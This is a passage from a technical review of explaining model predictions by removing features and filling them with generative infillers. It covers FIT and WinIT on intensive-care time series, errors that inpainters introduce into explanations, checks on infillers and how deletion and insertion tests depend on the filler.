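3. Run the explained model on each completed record and average its predictions.
4. Compare this average with the full prediction, and compare the full prediction with the one from the previous step.

The generator's output is a multivariate normal distribution with a full covariance matrix, so step 2 can use the same formulas as the Gaussian sampler for tables. Suppose the generator predicts a mean heart rate of 90 and a mean systolic blood pressure of 110, with standard deviations of 10 and 15 and a correlation of −0.6. If the observed heart rate is 110, the draws for blood pressure have a mean of 92 and a standard deviation of 12.

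The score is a difference between two KL divergences:

$$I(S,t) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid X_{0:t})\,\|\,p(y \mid X_{0:t-1})\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid X_{0:t})\,\|\,p(y \mid X_{0:t-1}, x_{S,t})\big)$$

Here $X_{0:t}$ is everything measured up to time $t$. The first term measures how much the prediction changed at this step, and the second measures how much of that change $S$ does not explain.

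Suppose the predicted risk was 0.3 before the new measurements and 0.8 after them, and its average is 0.7 when only the heart rate is known. The first term is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.7) = 0.534. The second is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) = 0.026. The heart rate's score is the difference, about 0.51 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) out of a possible 0.534. If the average had stayed at 0.3, the score would be 0, and if it had fallen to 0.2, the score would be −0.30.

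FIT measures what $S$ contributes when it is the first of the new measurements to become known. Redundant measurements can therefore each get full credit, whereas in prediction difference analysis they can all score zero. But FIT can also give credit to a feature the model ignores, as conditional Shapley values can.

### Simulated series with a known answer

Tonekaboni and colleagues tested FIT on three kinds of simulated data, each with three features. In the Spike data, the label changes to 1 at the first spike in one feature, and that spike is the only correct answer. In the State and Switch-Feature data, a hidden state determines which feature the label depends on, and the correct answers are the relevant features when the state changes. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 if a method ranks all the correct answers first.

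| Method | Spike | State | Switch-Feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.866 | 0.171 | 0.159 |
| Replacing a value with a random draw from the data | 0.932 | 0.025 | 0.048 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.671 | 0.041 | 0.045 |

FIT did far better than the other methods on the two harder datasets, though its scores there were still low. The test's definition of a correct answer favored FIT, which assigns importance to a feature only when the prediction changes. Tonekaboni and colleagues report that gradient methods often found the right feature but kept assigning it importance for as long as the state lasted.

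In another experiment, Tonekaboni and colleagues isolated the generator's contribution by keeping FIT's score but replacing the generator with simpler fillers. AUPRC fell from 0.15 to 0.03 whether they filled in the previous value or the mean. This is the most direct evidence for generative sampling in time series, although it comes from simulated data.

### WinIT: credit for delayed effects

FIT fails when a measurement affects the prediction only after a delay. Suppose a model raises an alarm probability from 0.1 to 0.9 two hours after a spike, which occurs at hour 5. The prediction doesn't change at hour 5, so the spike scores 0. By hour 7 the spike is part of the past, so the model returns 0.9 whatever values the generator samples for that hour. FIT's second term is then zero for every feature, and each measurement at hour 7 scores the full 1.76 nats even though none of them affects the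 prediction.

Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, address this with Windowed Feature Importance in Time (WinIT). It removes one feature over a run of steps and keeps all the others. Let $i(a,b)$ be the change in the prediction at time $b$ when generated values replace the feature from time $a$ to time $b$, added up over the classes. The importance of the value at time $a$ for the prediction at time $b$ is

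$$I(a,b) = i(a,b) - i(a+1,b)$$

In the alarm example, replacing hours 5 to 7 returns the probability to about 0.1. Both class probabilities change by 0.8, so $i(5,7)$ is 1.6. Replacing only hours 6 and 7 leaves the spike in place, so $i(6,7)$ is 0 and the spike's score is 1.6. Hour 4 scores 0 because replacing hours 4 to 7 has the same effect as replacing hours 5 to 7.

WinIT then averages a value's importance over the predictions in a window that starts with the current step. A two-step window would end at hour 6 and miss the alarm, but a three-step window would include it.

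Leung and colleagues built the Delayed Spike dataset, with 240 observations per series, to represent this case. WinIT's AUPRC was 0.996 and FIT's was 0.002. The true spike's average rank was 1.004 under WinIT and 168 under FIT. WinIT's performance rose until the window reached three steps and then levelled off. However, DeepLIFT, a gradient-based method with no generator, scored 0.883, so finding a delayed effect doesn't require generative sampling.

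Because WinIT replaces one feature at a time, a feature the model doesn't use always scores zero. But its generator is cruder than FIT's. It predicts the removed feature only from the past, without using the other features' values inside the window. In the earlier example, it would draw blood pressures around 110 instead of around 92, even with the heart rate at 110. WinIT's replacements therefore preserve links over time but can still create splices across features.

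The generator also uses a normal distribution with a diagonal covariance matrix, which makes the draws for different hours independent given the past. If each hour's draw has a standard deviation of 10, the random part of the change from one hour to the next has a standard deviation of about 14, which is too large for a vital sign that normally drifts slowly.

### Intensive-care records

Both teams used MIMIC-III, a database of about 40,000 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. Their models predicted death from hourly values of 8 vital signs and 20 laboratory measurements over 48 hours. To test an explanation, they removed the observations it scored highest and measured the fall in the model's AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a patient who died above one who survived.

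For patients whose predicted risk had changed sharply, Tonekaboni and colleagues removed the 50 observations per patient that each method scored highest. AUROC fell by 0.133 with FIT and by 0.095 with the next best method. When they removed the top 5% of observations across all patients, FIT and DeepLIFT were nearly level, with drops of 0.046 and 0.045. For a second model, which predicted treatments such as ventilation, several simpler methods matched or beat FIT.

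In Leung and colleagues' version of the top 5% test, AUROC fell by 0.098 with WinIT, 0.066 with FIT and 0.049 with random draws from the data. They used a ten-hour window and three draws from the generator, because more draws did not significantly improve the results.

How these tests remove an observation affects the ranking. Replacing one hour's value does little if the next hour's value is nearly the same, so both teams also overwrote every later value of that feature. Leung and colleagues note that this favours methods that flag early observations, since removing those erases more of the record. They tried two alternatives. One stopped overwriting once the real value had moved by more than a standard deviation, and the other also fixed the total number of overwritten values. WinIT stayed ahead under all three rules, but the order of the gradient methods and the other removal methods changed.

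### Masks with fixed or learned fillers

Mask-learning methods search for the observations that matter instead of scoring each one separately. Dynamask (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) adjusts a mask over the whole record and fills the masked parts with a blur or a moving average, which requires no generator. ExtremalMask (2023) learns the filler together with the mask, so the filler can draw on the whole series.

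Training chooses the learned filler for its effect on the explained model's output. Like the classifier-steered image fills, it therefore doesn't estimate $v(S)$.

Yadav and Subbian prefer both mask methods to FIT for models that predict continuously. Their model predicted circulatory failure every five minutes from 231 features. FIT's scores changed abruptly between steps, while the mask methods gave smoother maps with high scores shortly before the failures. But they judged the maps by eye for only two patients. Dynamask also explicitly rewards smoothness, while FIT is meant to react to abrupt changes in the prediction. The smoother maps may be easier to read, but they aren't necessarily more accurate.

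Tied scores complicate the comparison on simulated data. Dynamask's AUPRC on the State data was 0.278, slightly above WinIT's 0.260. But Dynamask's scores are almost all close to 0 or 1. When Leung and colleagues calculated the area without interpolating between points, its AUPRC fell to 0.038, while WinIT's didn't change.

TimeX++ is designed to combine a learned mask with realistic inputs. In *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a network to turn the masked series back into a plausible one, penalizing departures from the distribution of real series. The network's output must also preserve the model's label, so the model again influences that output.

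### Retests in 2025 and 2026

Later comparisons have been much less favourable to FIT and WinIT. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, argue that removing many observations at once hides important ones, because the effects of those that raise the prediction cancel the effects of those that lower it. They remove observations one at a time, in order of importance, and add up the sizes of the changes in the prediction.

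In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested five model designs on MIMIC-III and its successor, MIMIC-IV. They replaced each removed value with the patient's reading of the same variable that was closest in time. Higher values in the table are better, but the rows use different scales.

| Test | FIT | WinIT | Dynamask | Integrated gradients |
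|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leung and colleagues: fall in AUROC, top 50 removed, later values overwritten | 0.073 | 0.099 | 0.082 | 0.020 |
| Jang and colleagues: summed changes, top 50 set to zero | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.052 | 0.342 |
| Yeo and colleagues: change in prediction, range over five models | – | 0.020–0.032 | 0.012–0.034 | 0.031–0.067 |

On the same database, WinIT scored five times as high as integrated gradients in the first row and about a seventeenth as high in the second. The choice of replacement values explains part of the reversal. Jang and colleagues set removed values to zero, which is also the baseline that integrated gradients uses. When they used averages instead, the score for integrated gradients halved to 0.172. They left FIT and WinIT out of their main comparison using averages.

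Setting a single hour to zero also puts a sudden jump into a smooth record. Methods therefore score well on the test if they find where the model is most sensitive to such jumps, whereas WinIT looks for values that would change the prediction if replaced with plausible alternatives. Jang and colleagues' results are good evidence that FIT and WinIT don't find the points where the network reacts most to a zero, but weaker evidence about which readings mattered for the patient's prediction.

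Learned fillers had mixed results in the same study. When a fifth of each record was masked at once, the model kept its original prediction in 93.2% of cases with ExtremalMask's scores and 98.9% with WinIT's (lower is better). ExtremalMask also beat WinIT on the summed changes, scoring 0.204, but TimeX++ scored only 0.027.

Yeo and colleagues also checked whether high scores fell on readings that a standard measure of organ failure counts as severe. WinIT did better than integrated gradients on four of the five models. This check measures how well the scores agree with clinical judgement, which a model may not share. *TimeSAE* (2026) leaves FIT out of its comparisons on the grounds that WinIT performs better.

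### Where sampling breaks down

Strong autocorrelation makes a removed value easy to recover from its neighbours, as with predictable image patches and words. If hourly readings have a correlation of 0.95 with the previous hour, predicting the next reading from past ones leaves a typical error of 31% of the usual spread. Suppose a patient's lactate stays at the same high level for a day, and a linear model uses only the latest value. Replacing the latest hour removes only 5% of the high level's effect. Replacing the last ten hours removes 40%, but WinIT scores each hour by the difference between successive windows, so no hour gets more than 5%.

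*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) tests this with series of two correlated values. FIT and WinIT correctly gave the earlier value zero attribution when the model ignored it, but incorrectly did the same when the model used it. Kernel SHAP detected that use, but it also credited the earlier value in a third model whose output on real data didn't depend on it. The test is very small, and the zeros may be partly due to the earlier value being the first in the series, which left the generators no past from which to predict it. The paper nevertheless describes conditional samplers as the most promising starting point and calls for better ones.

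**Drift over long windows** has the opposite effect. A generator that uses its own predictions as input repeats its errors at every step. If it learns a correlation of 0.90 between consecutive hourly readings instead of 0.95, it underestimates how far a reading will stay from the average by 5% after one hour and 42% after ten. As the window gets longer, its draws get closer to marginal removal. Leung and colleagues saw no loss of performance with windows of up to 20 hours, but they tested how well observations were ranked, not how realistic the draws were. A user can check the draws by hiding the last hours of held-out records and comparing generated with real values at each distance from the last visible reading. The window should end while the generator still does better than random draws from the data.

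**Informative gaps** are common in clinical records because staff order a test when they suspect a problem. FIT's experiments filled gaps in vital signs with averages and gaps in laboratory tests with the last known result before training the generator. A generator trained on such records learns that laboratory values stay exactly constant for hours, and it can't generate a missing measurement.

Yeo and colleagues' models instead read a list of the measurements that staff took. The team tried several ways of adapting FIT's and WinIT's generators to these irregular records, but deleting measurements worked best. The WinIT figures in the table's last row therefore come from a version with no generator. Deletion is natural for a model that learned from incomplete records, but the absence of a measurement also carries information. If doctors usually measure lactate in patients they are worried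 about, deleting the result may act as evidence that they weren't worried.

### When a generator is worth training

Once trained, FIT took 353 seconds to explain 200 MIMIC-III records, compared with 126 seconds for integrated gradients and 5 for DeepLIFT. WinIT's running time grows in proportion to its window. These running times are manageable for a single study, so the stronger objection is that the benefit on real records remains uncertain. The experiment that changed only FIT's filler used simulated data, and deletion beat the generators on irregular clinical records. WinIT outperforms FIT but also uses a different score and a longer window, so its lead is little evidence of whether sampling itself helps.

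A generator still makes sense for densely and regularly measured series when users need to know which new reading changed a prediction and filling with the last value or the average would be clearly unrealistic. For delayed effects, WinIT is the better choice, preferably with a generator that also conditions on the other features in the window. For sparse records, deleting measurements is better if the model accepts gaps. For both dense and sparse data, users should also score whole features over long periods, since a steady reading can determine a prediction even when no single hour stands out.

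## When the infiller's errors enter the explanation

A removal score depends on both the model being explained and the infiller. If the infiller generates values with the wrong frequencies, the explained model is evaluated on the wrong mix of inputs, and this error can't be detected from the score alone.

### How large the error can be

Let $p$ be the true distribution of the missing values given the kept ones, and $q$ the infiller's version of it. The total variation distance between them is half the summed difference in probability over all possible fills $r$:

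$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_r |q(r)-p(r)|$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same fill. It also equals the largest gap between $p$ and $q$ in the probability of any event, such as "the fill contains a dog".

If the model's output $f$ lies between 0 and 1, the error in $v(S)$ can't exceed this distance:

$$\hat v(S)-v(S)=\sum_r f(x_S,r)\,\big[q(r)-p(r)\big]$$

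$$\leq \sum_{r:\;q(r)>p(r)}\big[q(r)-p(r)\big]=\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$$

The second line drops the negative terms and replaces $f$ with 1, its largest possible value. Swapping $p$ and $q$ gives the same limit for errors in the other direction. The limit applies to the average over all the infiller's possible fills, so averaging only a few fills adds random error.

Suppose a classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 when a dog is visible and 0.05 when none is. We remove the region that contains the dog. Given the rest of the photograph, 10% of true completions would have a dog there, but the inpainter paints one in 40% of its completions.

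| | Fills with a dog | $v(S)$ | Importance of the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| True completions | 10% | 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135 | 0.765 |
| Inpainter | 40% | 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.39 | 0.51 |

The region loses a third of its importance even though the classifier hasn't changed. If the fills are otherwise right, the distance is 0.3. The actual error is smaller, at 0.255, because a dog changes the output by 0.85 rather than 1.

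The limit is often far too pessimistic. An inpainter that paints all grass slightly too green could have a distance near 1, even if the difference doesn't affect the classifier's output. An inpainter that always returns the same fill also has a distance near 1, however good that fill is, because any exact pattern of pixels is extremely improbable. The limit doesn't cover scores in log-odds, because log-odds have no maximum.

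Chang and colleagues acknowledged that the generator's accuracy limits their method, and expected the method to improve as generators did. Generators now produce much more realistic images, but they can still produce them with the wrong frequencies. In the example, the inpainter could draw dogs at the wrong rate even if every dog looked perfect.

### When a repainted object is an error

An infiller is sometimes right to paint the dog back. Conditional removal treats the region as unknown, so a dog should appear in 10% of fills. If a study instead erases objects to measure what the classifier does when there is no dog, no fill should contain one. The correct output is then 0.05 and the importance is 0.85. Anyone who discards all fills with a dog has switched from conditional removal to object erasure, and should say so.

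Inpainting researchers mostly work on the second question. In *Aligned Stable Inpainting*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) call an object in a fill unwanted if the visible context doesn't support it. They steer the generator towards the output of another network trained to minimise squared error. That output is roughly the average of all possible completions, so it is blurry but seldom contains a distinct object. On 2,000 test images, human judges counted 274 cases of invented objects for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 27 for the newer FLUX-Fill, and 5 for FLUX-Fill with the latest version of this steering.

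That is a large improvement for erasing objects, but steering could overshoot in conditional removal. If it suppressed the dog completely, the region's importance would be 0.85 instead of 0.765.

### Kinds of error and how to recognise them

| Error | What a reviewer sees | Usual effect on the removed region's score |
|---|---|---|
| Object repainted from context | The object or part of it comes back | Too low |
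| Another class's object invented | Something new stands in the hole | Too high |
| Texture copied from the kept region | Repeated objects or patches | Too low if the copied texture supports the class |
| Rare group filled with majority values | Ordinary-looking values that don't suit this case | Wrong in either direction, mainly for that group |
| Single fill hides variety | Nothing, until someone draws another fill | Wrong in either direction |

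Wang and colleagues attribute repainting, in which the inpainter restores a removed object, partly to shadows, the shape of the mask and similar objects nearby, which can all reveal what was there. They also attribute it to training. Many inpainters are trained on randomly masked images with captions for the whole picture, so they learn to rebuild objects that the mask covers completely. Widening the mask helped with the rose hips that Lindl and colleagues removed, but it won't hide a long shadow. A language model that restores a predictable word has the same effect on a text explanation.

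If the infiller invents an object, that object can by itself lower the original class's probability, because it gives the classifier evidence for another class. The risk grows with the size of the infilled region, so *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* avoids inpainting more than half of an image.

The inpainter can also make the opposite error and leave out an object that the researcher requested. When Aghakishiyeva and colleagues tried to replace seals with boats in 44 images, 24 edits removed the seal without adding a boat. The detector stopped finding seals in 26 of the 44 images (59%), but only 10 of those 26 contained a plausible boat, so the overall rate reflects removal more than replacement.

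Copied content is hard to catch automatically because it matches the rest of the picture. In *ERASCORE*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had eight methods remove a paddle from a photograph of a table with balls on it. One method filled the hole with copies of a ball. A score based on whether each patch of the fill resembled something in the scene ranked this output first of the eight, while human raters ranked it seventh. Lee and colleagues therefore added a check on whole objects and their depth, which detected that the new balls stood in front of the table and moved the output down to fifth.

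Explanations can be wrong for **rare groups** even if the infiller is accurate on average. Suppose, in another invented example, that 1 patient in 100 belongs to a group whose blood test is high 80% of the time, compared with 10% for everyone else. The model returns 0.9 for a high result and 0.1 for a low one. If we remove the test result of someone in the group, $v(S)$ should be 0.74. An infiller that ignores the group gives 0.19, so a high result, which is normal for this group, gets an importance of 0.71 instead of 0.16.

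The problem is easy to miss in MSE_v over all patients, which rises only from 0.058 to 0.061. For the group alone, MSE_v rises from 0.10 to 0.41, so anyone explaining predictions for a minority should calculate it separately for that minority.

**A single fill** can't represent a mixture. In the dog example, it gives the region an importance of either 0 or 0.85, never the average of 0.51. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues used one fixed random seed in all their experiments. This makes the fills reproducible but doesn't show how much they would change with another seed, though they warn that their results depend on the seed.

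### Feathers in the background

Agarwal and Nguyen tested DeepFill on 50 photographs of birds. When they cut out the bird, DeepFill filled the hole with believable scenery. But when they kept the bird and hid everything else, the new backgrounds contained feathers and beaks copied from the bird. Their explanation that DeepFill hadn't learned to create a scene around a lone object is convincing, though they judged the fills by eye and give no counts.

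This is why Agarwal and Nguyen searched for a deletion region, where the inpainter can replace only the object. In Chang and colleagues' search for a supporting region, which preserves the prediction, the inpainter must replace nearly everything except the object.

Chang and colleagues chose preservation because a deletion search, like an adversarial attack, can alter the classifier's output through meaningless changes. They also suggested that background texture might be easier for a generator to fill. That doesn't necessarily contradict the bird test, since a generator can probably fill in background easily when some of it is visible, but not when it has to invent all of it.

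The inpainter's errors also make preservation maps too small and deletion maps too large. Feathers painted into the background add evidence for the bird, so a preservation search can keep fewer pixels. In a deletion search, an inpainter that repaints the bird keeps the predicted probability high, so the search has to remove more pixels.

One of Chang and colleagues' tests favoured inpainters that rebuild objects. They removed random pixels from 1,000 images and preferred fillers that left the classifier more confident in the original class. This is reasonable for scattered gaps, which shouldn't destroy an object. But an inpainter that does well on this test may also reconstruct a bird from a few kept pixels, and a preservation search will then select those pixels as enough to identify the bird. Repainting can't explain all of their results, though, because their maps also did well on the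 saliency metric, which doesn't use an inpainter.

Which objective is safer depends on the inpainter, so it makes sense to run both on a few dozen images and look at the final fills. If parts of the object appear in the filled background, that is a reason to prefer deletion. There is reason to prefer preservation if the deletion map is made of scattered specks.

### Erased lesions that specialists still see

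In medical images, it can be difficult to separate the infiller's contribution from that of the model being explained. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) used LaMa to erase lesions from 219 images, including colonoscopy frames, chest X-rays and brain scans. They then asked nine commercial vision-language models whether the finding was present. The models still reported it on 41% to 62% of the edited images, compared with 9% to 31% of unedited images without a lesion.

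This could mean that the models rely on the surroundings, or that LaMa hadn't fully erased the lesions. To find out, a radiologist and a gastroenterologist read a sample of the images without knowing which had been edited.

| LaMa erasures | Number | Finding reported by the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist still saw the finding | 16 | 64.6% |
| Specialist accepted the erasure | 20 | 43.3% |
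| All | 36 | about 53% |

So LaMa's failures account for some of the persistence, but much of it remains on images a specialist accepted. The 43.3% has a 95% interval of 32% to 56%, and only one specialist has judged each type of image. The specialists also reported a finding on 5 of 36 unedited lesion-free images, so some of the 16 rejections may be their mistakes.

Stable Diffusion did no better overall, and the specialists still saw the finding in 17 of 36 erasures. It seemed worse than LaMa on radiology images and better on colonoscopy, but the numbers are too small to rank the two.

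The models also reported a finding more often when the question was generic (52% of erased polyps) than when it named a polyp (27%). "Yes" is the correct answer to a generic question if another abnormality remains, and in that case neither the inpainter nor the model has made a mistake.

Counterfactual images are even harder to interpret because the classifier helps create them. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) warns that these images may reflect the classifier's decision boundary, patterns the generator has learned, or artefacts of the optimisation.

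### Checking the infiller

Reviewers should first check whether each fill has removed the object and whether it has added anything new. Wen and colleagues had two people check each image and reviewed it again if either said that the object remained. But the check covered only the removed object, so a fill that added a new one could have passed.

Reviewers should also see unedited images without the object. In an earlier round of Gurram and colleagues' study, two trainee doctors reported a finding in 55% of their readings of erased images, but they also did so in 36% of their readings of lesion-free images, so LaMa's errors can't be assumed to account for the full 55%.

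If there are too many fills to inspect, software can help choose which ones people should look at. Lee and colleagues compared automatic scores with rankings by 117 people, using 808 images. Their own score had an average rank correlation of 0.67 with the human rankings, while the best general measure of image quality reached only 0.29. A realism score is therefore a poor substitute for inspection. People agreed much more often on the worst output than on the best, which suggests inspection is better for rejecting bad fills than for choosing between good ones.

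Human reviewers miss some traces of editing. The two specialists were only slightly better than chance at recognising edited images, but a network trained for the task did considerably better. One likely source of these traces is that many modern inpainters compress and decode the image, which Wang and colleagues found can shift its colours and leave a seam around the mask.

Gurram and colleagues controlled for such traces with a matched edit, using the same tool to fill a region of the same shape elsewhere in the image while leaving the lesion intact. They then calculated how often a model answered that there was no lesion, and subtracted the rate for these control images from the rate for images with the lesion erased. A model that reacts only to editing gets a difference of zero.

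The next step is to repeat the analysis with a second infiller of a different type, using the same masks. Gurram and colleagues did this for 125 cases with Stable Diffusion and TELEA, an older, non-generative tool. The table gives the difference between erased and control images. Higher values mean the answers depended more on the lesion.

| Model | TELEA | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.560 | 0.392 |
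| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.296 | 0.352 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.256 | 0.256 |

Gemini's lead over Claude is 0.264 with TELEA and 0.040 with the other tool, so a study that used only TELEA would have reported a large difference between the two models. Researchers should report both results when the choice of tool changes a conclusion this much.

It is useful to draw several fills for each mask and report the standard deviation of the model's output along with the average. In the dog example, a single fill has a standard deviation of 0.42, and the average of ten has a standard error of 0.13. But the spread measures only random error. With 1,000 fills, the estimate would be 0.39 with a standard error of 0.01, still far from the true value of 0.135. For the same reason, Chang and colleagues' finding that four random seeds gave similar maps doesn't show that their inpainter was unbiased.

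Finally, a researcher can test the infiller with a planted cue. The researcher adds a small mark to some images, trains a classifier that relies on it, and has the infiller remove it. The classifier's output on the filled image should match its output on the unmarked original. Suppose the classifier gives 0.95 with the mark, 0.20 on the original and 0.45 on the filled image. The mark's true effect is 0.75 (0.95 − 0.20), but the explanation gives 0.50 (0.95 − 0.45).

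Researchers can also use a planted cue to check whether the infiller produces a feature at the wrong frequency. If they add the mark at random to 10% of the images used to train the infiller, about 10% of its fills should contain the mark. A rate of 40% would mean the total variation distance averages at least 0.3. This is one of the few ways to learn anything about that distance for photographs, though an infiller may handle a simple mark much better than a lesion or an animal.

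*HalluGen* (2025) uses a diffusion model to plant plausible errors at chosen places in an image, so that researchers can evaluate image restoration. Researchers could use the same approach to create fills with known errors and test more realistically which of the earlier checks catch them.

Gurram and colleagues tried the reverse on an early version of MedScope-4B, a model they had trained on edited images. The model reported 87% of lesions as absent after a full erasure, but only 7% after they pasted the original lesion pixels back into the erased image. The seam alone therefore couldn't explain the model's answers.

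Even so, the finished MedScope-4B did much better on edited images than on real ones. On the main test, its difference between erased and control images was 0.758, compared with 0.338 for the model it was built from. The real images were 103 pairs of colonoscopy frames, each pair containing one frame with a polyp and one without, taken from the same video. Both models scored 0.243 on the corresponding measure. Where such natural pairs exist, they are worth testing alongside infilled images, because no infiller can affect the result.

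## Testing an explanation built on infilling

Inspecting the fills shows whether the infiller removed what it should, but not whether the scores rank the right features highest. Nobody knows the correct scores for a real model on real data, so researchers usually remove features in order of their scores and watch how the output changes. This test also needs a rule for removing features, and the choice of rule can determine which explanation performs best.

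### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes features from the highest score to the lowest. An insertion test starts with every feature removed and restores them in the same order. Let $T_i$ be the $i$ highest-scoring features and $v_{\text{test}}$ the value function that the test uses. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, define the two results as sums over the steps:

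$$\text{Deletion} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} v_{\text{test}}(D \setminus T_i), \qquad \text{Insertion} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} v_{\text{test}}(T_i)$$

When the scores are good, the output falls quickly under deletion and rises quickly under insertion, so a lower deletion result and a higher insertion result are better. $v_{\text{test}}$ can differ from the value function used to compute the scores.

The linear model $f = 3x_1 + x_2$, whose features have a correlation of 0.8, shows why this matters. For the input (1, 2), the Shapley values are 3 and 2 under marginal removal, and 1 and 4 under conditional removal. A deletion test therefore removes $x_1$ first for the marginal explanation and $x_2$ first for the conditional one. The output starts at 5 and ends at 0 in every case, and the table gives its value after the first removal.

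| Explanation | Scored with marginal removal | Scored with conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | **2** | 6.8 |
| Conditional | 3 | **3.8** |

Each explanation does better than the other when the test uses its own removal rule, although both sets of scores are exactly right by their own definitions. With two features, the matching explanation can never do worse, because $\phi_1 - \phi_2 = v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\})$. With more features it can do worse, but it still has an advantage.

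Picard and colleagues prove a related result for fixed fillers and linear models of any size. If the test sets removed features to zero, the best order is by weight times value, which favours methods such as integrated gradients. If the test adds random noise instead, only the weights matter, which favours methods that report the raw gradient. As printed, their noise is positive on average, so the order they give for this second test is best only if the noise is subtracted. Even with that correction, the best order depends on the filler.

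*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) similarly argues that, for language models, a method that scores features by zeroing them should in theory set the upper limit for performance on deletion and insertion tests that measure changes in probability.

### What would count as evidence

An explanation that wins under both rules has some evidence in its favour. If each explanation wins only under its own rule, the test doesn't show which is more accurate. *Double Trouble* found this pattern with input marginalization and deletion. An explanation that loses under its own rule was probably calculated badly, for example with a poor infiller or too few samples.

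*Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) compares RISE and RISE+ on an ordinary deletion test and a corrected one. RISE scores pixels by averaging a classifier's output over many random masks, and RISE+ corrects for out-of-distribution images. Lower scores are better on both tests.

| Classifier | Test | RISE | RISE+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Ordinary | 0.411 | 0.354 |
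| ResNet50 | Corrected | 0.256 | 0.192 |
| VGG16 | Ordinary | 0.398 | 0.372 |
| VGG16 | Corrected | 0.260 | 0.219 |

RISE+ does better in all four comparisons. For ResNet50, it improves the result by 25% on the corrected test and by 14% on the ordinary one. The 14% gain is better evidence because the ordinary test doesn't use the same correction as RISE+. For VGG16, the gain on the ordinary test is only 0.026, less than the margin of 0.039 printed beside RISE's result.

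When an infiller supplies the conditional column, the test should use a different infiller from the one that produced the explanation. FIDO's deletion test, for example, used the same inpainter as some of its maps. If that inpainter repaints removed objects, the test will confirm the explanation's mistake.

### Rankings that change with the filler

Picard and colleagues ran deletion tests on more than 15 explanation methods, using a ResNet50 and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The ranking of the methods changed greatly depending on the filler used to replace deleted pixels. Insertion tests gave a more stable ranking, but 80% of the insertion result came from images far from the training distribution, since insertion starts with an image made entirely of filler. The stable ranking may therefore mostly reflect how the classifier handles such images.

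Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, found that the choice of infiller can reverse a ranking of explanation methods. When they removed the highest-scoring features first, integrated gradients ranked first of three methods with pixels from other training images as filler, and last with a diffusion model. When they removed the lowest-scoring features first, it ranked last with the training-image pixels and first with the diffusion model.

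A filler's effect also depends on the model's training. Blücher and colleagues compared two models with the same ResNet50 design and found that only one still recognised images with many patches replaced by a constant colour. They attribute the difference to that model's more elaborate training, which taught it to ignore such patches.

Blücher and colleagues propose combining both removal orders in the symmetric relevance gain (SRG), which subtracts the result of removing the highest-scored features first from the result of removing the lowest-scored first. SRG gave consistent rankings across 40 removal strategies. Picard and colleagues then tried it with 12 explanation methods and 10 fillers and found it as unstable as the original tests. They suspect that the fillers Blücher and colleagues used removed too little information to reveal the instability.

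SRG can't settle the linear example either. After one removal, the marginal explanation scores 1 and the conditional one −1 if the test uses marginal removal, but they score −3 and 3 if it uses conditional removal. Subtraction may cancel a filler's general effect on the output, but the two removal rules measure different things, so the choice of rule still determines which explanation scores higher.

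Picard and colleagues also object to inpainting in these tests, where the predictable-patch problem recurs. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies only by the snow behind them. A correct explanation marks the snow, but the inpainter fills the gap with more snow, so the classifier's output doesn't fall and the explanation scores badly.

Their alternative is a fixed image designed to bring the activity in the network's second-to-last layer close to zero. They report that it removes more information than other fillers while staying closer to the training data. But they measure removal by how far the class scores shrink, and the image was designed to do almost exactly that, so some of the improvement follows from the design.

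*From Flexibility to Manipulation* warns that someone can change which method ranks first by choosing innocent-looking test settings, and recommends ranking methods across many settings. *FunnyBirds* (2023), by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, provides synthetic images of birds whose individual parts a researcher can remove without needing an infiller. Comparing these images with infilled versions would also measure the infiller's error directly, though the error might be larger or smaller on real photographs.

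### The 2025 inpainting metric

*Inpainting the Gaps* (2024) had already used inpainting to test explanations of vision transformers. On images with masked pixels, the explanations focused on the mask itself, which they didn't do on inpainted images. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* goes further and tests whether repainting the highest-scoring region changes the classifier's prediction to its second choice:

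1. Generate 20 images of each class with Stable Diffusion, using the class name as the prompt. Keep the class if the classifier recognises at least half of them. This left 661 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes for ResNet and VGG, and 704 for a vision transformer (ViT).
2. Reduce the explanation to scores for 16 × 16-pixel patches, because Stable Diffusion struggles to fill scattered pixels.
3. Inpaint the top 10% of patches, with the name of the classifier's second most probable class as the prompt. Repeat with larger shares, up to 50%. Beyond that, the inpainter often produces the second class simply by adding another object.
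4. Give a score of 0 if the classifier's top prediction doesn't become the second class. Otherwise, explain the new image in the same way. The score is the share of its top pixels that lie in the repainted area or already ranked among the top pixels for the second class in the original image.

Because the prompt names a target class, the fills are counterfactuals and don't estimate $v(S)$. The metric is therefore better for studying what distinguishes the top two classes than for measuring the effect of removing a region.

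The paper judges each test by how far it separates real explanations from random ones, and a larger separation is better. The AlexNet model classifies images only as cats or dogs.

| Test | ResNet | VGG | AlexNet | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
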